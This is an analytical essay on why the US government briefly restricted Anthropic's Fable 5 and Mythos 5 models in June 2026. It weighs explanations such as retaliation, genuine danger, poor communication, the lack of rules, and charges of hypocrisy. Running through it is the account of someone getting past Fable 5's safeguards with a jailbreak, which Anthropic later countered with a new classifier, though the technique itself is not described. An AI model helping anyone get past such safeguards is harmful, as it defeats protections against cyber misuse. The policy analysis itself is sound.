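The cybersecurity writer Tom Uren (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* that the company "needs to shut up about how dangerous its models are", because governments do not like hearing about a "cyber apocalypse". This advice is hard to follow for a company preparing to sell shares, because it has to tell investors about the risks it sees. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic acknowledged in its October prospectus that people within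 the company also worry about existential risk.

### Punishment of a critic

By June the administration had already told every federal agency to drop Anthropic and had declared the company a security risk, actions that a judge later found were retaliation for its criticism. This history made retaliation a natural suspicion in June too. Combs (2026), in *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?*, raised it in a headline three days after the order. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, listed the Pentagon dispute as one cause of the ban and complained that Anthropic had received "zero due process".

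Some officials encouraged the suspicion. Two days after the order, Hegseth boasted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever" and that events kept proving him right, Fortune reported. That weekend, his department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. According to Axios, Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat".

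The restriction was short for one meant to punish Anthropic. It lasted 18 days, and *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin returning on 1 July, the day after it ended. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and officials could have done it great harm by keeping its best products off the market through the summer. The commitments Anthropic published in return covered testing, jailbreaks, research and standards, but did not require it to stop criticising the government or accept the Pentagon's contract terms.

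The Pentagon dispute went very differently. Hegseth reaffirmed the supply chain designation on 3 June, and the government was still defending it in court that autumn. Hegseth and Emil Michael led that dispute, while Bessent and Lutnick led the one in June. But Trump was involved in both, and the June restriction could still have been a brief punishment. Anthropic left the June talks with new obligations and the threat that the controls could return.

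The request to OpenAI is also evidence against the punishment explanation, because OpenAI had made an agreement with the Pentagon without the constraints Anthropic wanted. The evidence would be stronger if the request had come before the restriction on Anthropic. Once officials had restricted Anthropic, they had a reason to treat a rival similarly, if only to appear consistent. They were also gentler with OpenAI, making a request instead of issuing an order backed by criminal penalties, as they had with Anthropic.

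A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated", and Sacks also rejected any link. These denials are weak evidence, since officials would deny a political motive whether or not they had one. Axios' report that the White House had led a thaw in relations after the Pentagon dispute is better evidence against a link, because the April talks about Mythos Preview support it. One official said that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now felt that "they screwed us". That sounds more like anger over that week's events than a plan to punish an old enemy, although angry officials can also be vindictive.

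Anthropic also responded differently to the June order. It had sued within a week of receiving the designation in March, but in June it negotiated, and the known lawsuit against the order came from a customer. When the controls ended, Anthropic said in a statement published by MLex (2026) that they had followed the government's discovery of Amazon's report. Business Standard's summary of the company's prospectus mentions the June restrictions and a warning that similar ones could follow, but no accusation of retaliation. However, Anthropic needed officials' goodwill to sell its best models, so it had good reason to be tactful.

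This assessment could change depending on why Amazon tested Fable 5. Nolan wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon did so on its own initiative or because the White House had asked it to. A White House request would make punishment much more plausible if officials were looking for a flaw only in Anthropic's model, but it would be sensible if they routinely asked large cloud companies to check powerful new models. Nobody has published evidence either way.

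### A real danger and a slow company

The officials' own explanation was that Fable 5 depended heavily on its safeguards, and someone had got past them within two days of the launch. The warning came from Amazon, which had a financial interest in Anthropic's success as an investor. Hundreds of millions of people had access to the model, so a delay of even a few days could give attackers time to copy the technique.

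According to Sacks, officials imposed the controls reluctantly, after Amodei had refused to act. Cai and Haslett (2026) wrote in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials had come to doubt Anthropic's earlier assurances about the safeguards.

This account fits well with how the restriction ended, since officials let Fable 5 return once Anthropic had trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique. It also fits the request to OpenAI, even though that came after the order, because officials worried about hacking would be expected to examine the next powerful model closely.

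The jailbreak doesn't explain as well why the order included Mythos 5. Members of Project Glasswing already had that model without its cybersecurity safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new and was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from them. Officials' suspicion that a company with Chinese ties had gained access to Mythos Preview would be a better reason, and would help explain why they restored Mythos 5 to approved American organisations before allowing the public to use Fable 5. The order makes more sense as a response to both worries than to the jailbreak alone, although officials mostly talked about the jailbreak.

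This explanation is weakest in its claim about the danger, because the government has published nothing to rebut Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do the same. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was slow, since Anthropic says officials gave it only 90 minutes.

There is much better evidence that officials were sincerely afraid than that their fear was justified. They had about a day to judge a technical report on a model whose maker had spent two months describing its dangers. They could easily have made an honest mistake, though Anthropic's defenders sometimes treat the weakness of the technical case as a sign of bad faith.

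### Two sides that could not talk

Axios presented the dispute as a clash of personalities. One person who knew how officials saw the matter compared the two sides to speakers of different languages, and suggested that an "attitude fix" might settle the dispute and leave everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy".

Tone could have mattered a great deal on 12 June because nobody could measure the flaw properly in a few hours, and officials had to decide whether to believe Anthropic when it told them the flaw was minor. They might have given a developer they trusted the weekend to investigate. Uren argued that data and expert testimony would not move this administration even if they entirely supported Anthropic's case. He advised the company to "just say yes!" the next time officials ask it to reassess its safeguards.

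Later events offer some support. The talks became easier once Tom Brown was leading them and Amodei had stepped back. OpenAI agreed to a limited release of GPT-5.6, and no export order followed.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of manners, however. Anthropic offered a new classifier and several commitments during the same weeks, so officials may have responded to those rather than to Brown. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose two products. It also had not yet released GPT-5.6, so agreeing meant delaying a product rather than recalling one. Uren's advice amounts to complying, which is different from communicating well, because a company can explain itself politely and still refuse to withdraw a product over a flaw it considers trivial.

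Most accounts of Anthropic's bad manners also come from people on the government's side. Uren accepts the claim that Anthropic "blew them off", but the company's side denies it. Officials communicated badly as well. They sent a letter that gave no reasons, and they disagreed among themselves about what Anthropic had to do next.

If Amodei's manner did make the difference, the government is open to criticism too, because access to a product used around the world would have depended on how one executive sounded on the telephone.

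### No rules to follow

Just Security's essay argues that the affair exposed how immature federal AI policy was. In January 2025 Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, which included a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). His own voluntary framework was not due until August 2026. The essay cites Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, who wrote that his June executive order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead", because it did not make the framework binding.

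Officials therefore had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak, no timetable for fixing one and no procedure for hearing the company's side. This accounts for the odd form of their response better than the other explanations do. Axios' sources called the response "a blunt instrument being hastily deployed instead of a scalpel". Officials used an export law to address a safety complaint, and a restriction on foreigners ended up cutting off Americans' access to the models.

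If the lack of rules caused the June restriction, officials should have improvised again when the next powerful model appeared. They did so with GPT-5.6, limiting it through a request with no published legal basis.

But not every alarm would have produced such a response. Officials issued no order over the AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which looks more serious than Amazon's, or over the one a hacker claimed shortly after the launch. Amazon's chief executive, however, could speak directly to the Treasury Secretary. Officials had no procedure for receiving and ranking such reports, so the attention a flaw got depended on who reported it. Uren similarly criticized relying on an executive's phone calls to manage serious national security risks.

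The lack of rules also left officials with choices. They could have limited the order to China, explained their reasons in writing, or allowed a few days for testing. No law required the government to act that Friday, although a White House official told Axios, "Our hands were tied." Officials must have had other reasons for choosing such a harsh measure, possibly fear, anger or distrust.

Other commentators thought a conflict was coming whatever the rules were. Thompson had already argued that Anthropic and the government would inevitably clash. He wrote that people who said Mythos was not powerful enough to justify the order were missing the point, because a later model would be even if Mythos was not. *Battle with Anthropic is the start of a new conflict* (2026), a column in the Oman Observer, called the conflict "overdetermined" because AI gives governments and companies too much power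 to fight over. It also mocked Anthropic for wanting democratic oversight and then shouting "No, not like that!" whenever the administration acted.

A presidential memorandum from the week before the order supports this view. It directed national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. Just Security pointed out that the government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in much the same way. A struggle for control helps explain why the two sides were likely to clash over some model eventually, but it does little to explain why they clashed in June over this jailbreak. Clear rules might have led to an ordinary hearing instead.

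### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people who argued about the order were also arguing about Anthropic's character. The latter argument had begun in October 2025, when co-founder Jack Clark published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, noted that Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. According to 404 Media, Clark called the technology "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

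Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The accusation has a plausible logic, since frightened voters demand rules, and a large company can pay to comply with rules that might ruin a small competitor.

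Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) called it "convenient" for people who want faster AI development to dismiss all talk of safety as a commercial tactic.

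Sacks's charge does not fit the state laws Anthropic supported very well, because both exempt smaller companies. It also seems inconsistent with his defence of the June order. In October he accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI, but eight months later he defended taking its product off the market on the grounds that it was too dangerous. He could answer that Mythos Preview had appeared in between, or that a person can doubt stories about human extinction and still worry about hackers. But by giving the first answer, he would concede that Anthropic had something real to warn about. Masnick found a similar inconsistency among Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley, some of whom had feared that Joe Biden would shut down powerful models but cheered when Trump did it.

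The broadest attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

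The signatories share a complaint about Anthropic, but they have no common remedy and disagree about what should happen to AI. Leaders of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Such a varied group is unlikely to be acting from a single commercial or political interest.

Their complaints vary in strength:

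- **Racing:** This is the strongest. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center for AI Safety objected that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz read the prospectus in much the same way.
- **Weakened pledges:** Anthropic did weaken its safety policy, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is wrong. The company announced the change, published the new text and explained it to *TIME*.
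- **Lobbying:** The statement accuses Anthropic of seeking "self-serving regulation", and the Center for AI Safety says it lobbied to weaken safety bills. Sacks had accused it of promoting too much regulation. Both complaints could be true if Anthropic wants rules that happen to suit it, but its critics do not agree on whether it asks for too much regulation or too little.

The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The signatories were therefore objecting that Anthropic's conduct did not match its image. They did not claim that its models were more dangerous than other companies' models, although readers could easily take "not a safe AI company" to mean that.

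Anthropic's defenders answer that people can sincerely fear what they build, a view in keeping with the company's founding bet. Clark made a version of this argument in his essay, writing that people would have to acknowledge the "creature" as real and master their fears before they could tame it. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's report on the prospectus. An opponent of AI would find his work indefensible given that estimate, but Amodei could see it as a reason to do the work carefully.

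Some of Anthropic's harshest critics accept that it is sincere and find this more worrying. Thompson compares the company to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right. He fears the same self-assurance in people building far more powerful technology. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Sacks accused Anthropic of a calculated strategy, whereas Hendrycks and Thompson were describing self-deception. Proof that Anthropic meant what it said would therefore rebut Sacks's accusation but would not address the concern Hendrycks and Thompson raised.

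Anthropic gave its defenders some new evidence on 30 November. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. A newly listed company has reasons to keep selling new products, so the pause is hard to dismiss as mere advertising. But the pause covers only releases, so it does not address the complaint about racing.

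Anthropic's motives don't explain the June order. They were presumably the same on 9 June, when officials let the company release Fable 5, as on 12 June, when officials restricted the model. Amazon's technique would have worked just as well, and been just as dangerous, whatever those motives were.

Anthropic's character could have mattered only through what officials believed about it, and officials who thought the company cynical should have been less afraid. Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerates its models' powers to sell them has little reason to panic when somebody gets past the safeguards. Officials may still have distrusted Amodei's assurance that the flaw was minor, because he had an interest in keeping the product on sale. That distrust would help explain why the two sides dealt with each other so badly, whether or not Anthropic is hypocritical.

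### Whether caution made Anthropic a target

The Next Web concluded that being the safety-conscious laboratory does not protect a company from the state and instead "earns you a target". The first claim holds for June, when Anthropic did not get even a weekend to investigate the jailbreak despite its reputation for care. The second is true of the Pentagon dispute, where officials objected to the safety limits themselves, as Lee had anticipated in a column the previous October.

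The safety-leader paradox describes the June order poorly. Officials complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too weak, and they relented after Anthropic made them stricter. A less cautious company with the same model would have given officials more reason to act.

OpenAI is the closest available comparison. It had been more accommodating to the Pentagon, and officials still asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. They treated it more mildly than Anthropic, but it also had better relations with the administration, had not yet released its model, and had Anthropic's example to learn from. Anthropic, for its part, was outspoken, politically unpopular and briefly ahead of its rivals. With only two companies to compare, nobody can tell how much of the difference in treatment was due to Anthropic's concern for safety.

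Anthropic itself takes the risk seriously. Stanciuc reported that its October prospectus warned of investigations and of worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. The company also said its positions "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". In September, Trump attacked Amodei on social media, calling him a "perfect little angel", but he also signed the White House Accord with Anthropic and five other companies that month.

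Anthropic told investors that it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out about AI policy, but other developers may become more guarded. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI laboratories from being open with the government about their models. Developers who believe that candour made Anthropic a target have a reason to keep quiet, whether or not they are right. If they do, officials would learn later about the next model with dangerous abilities.
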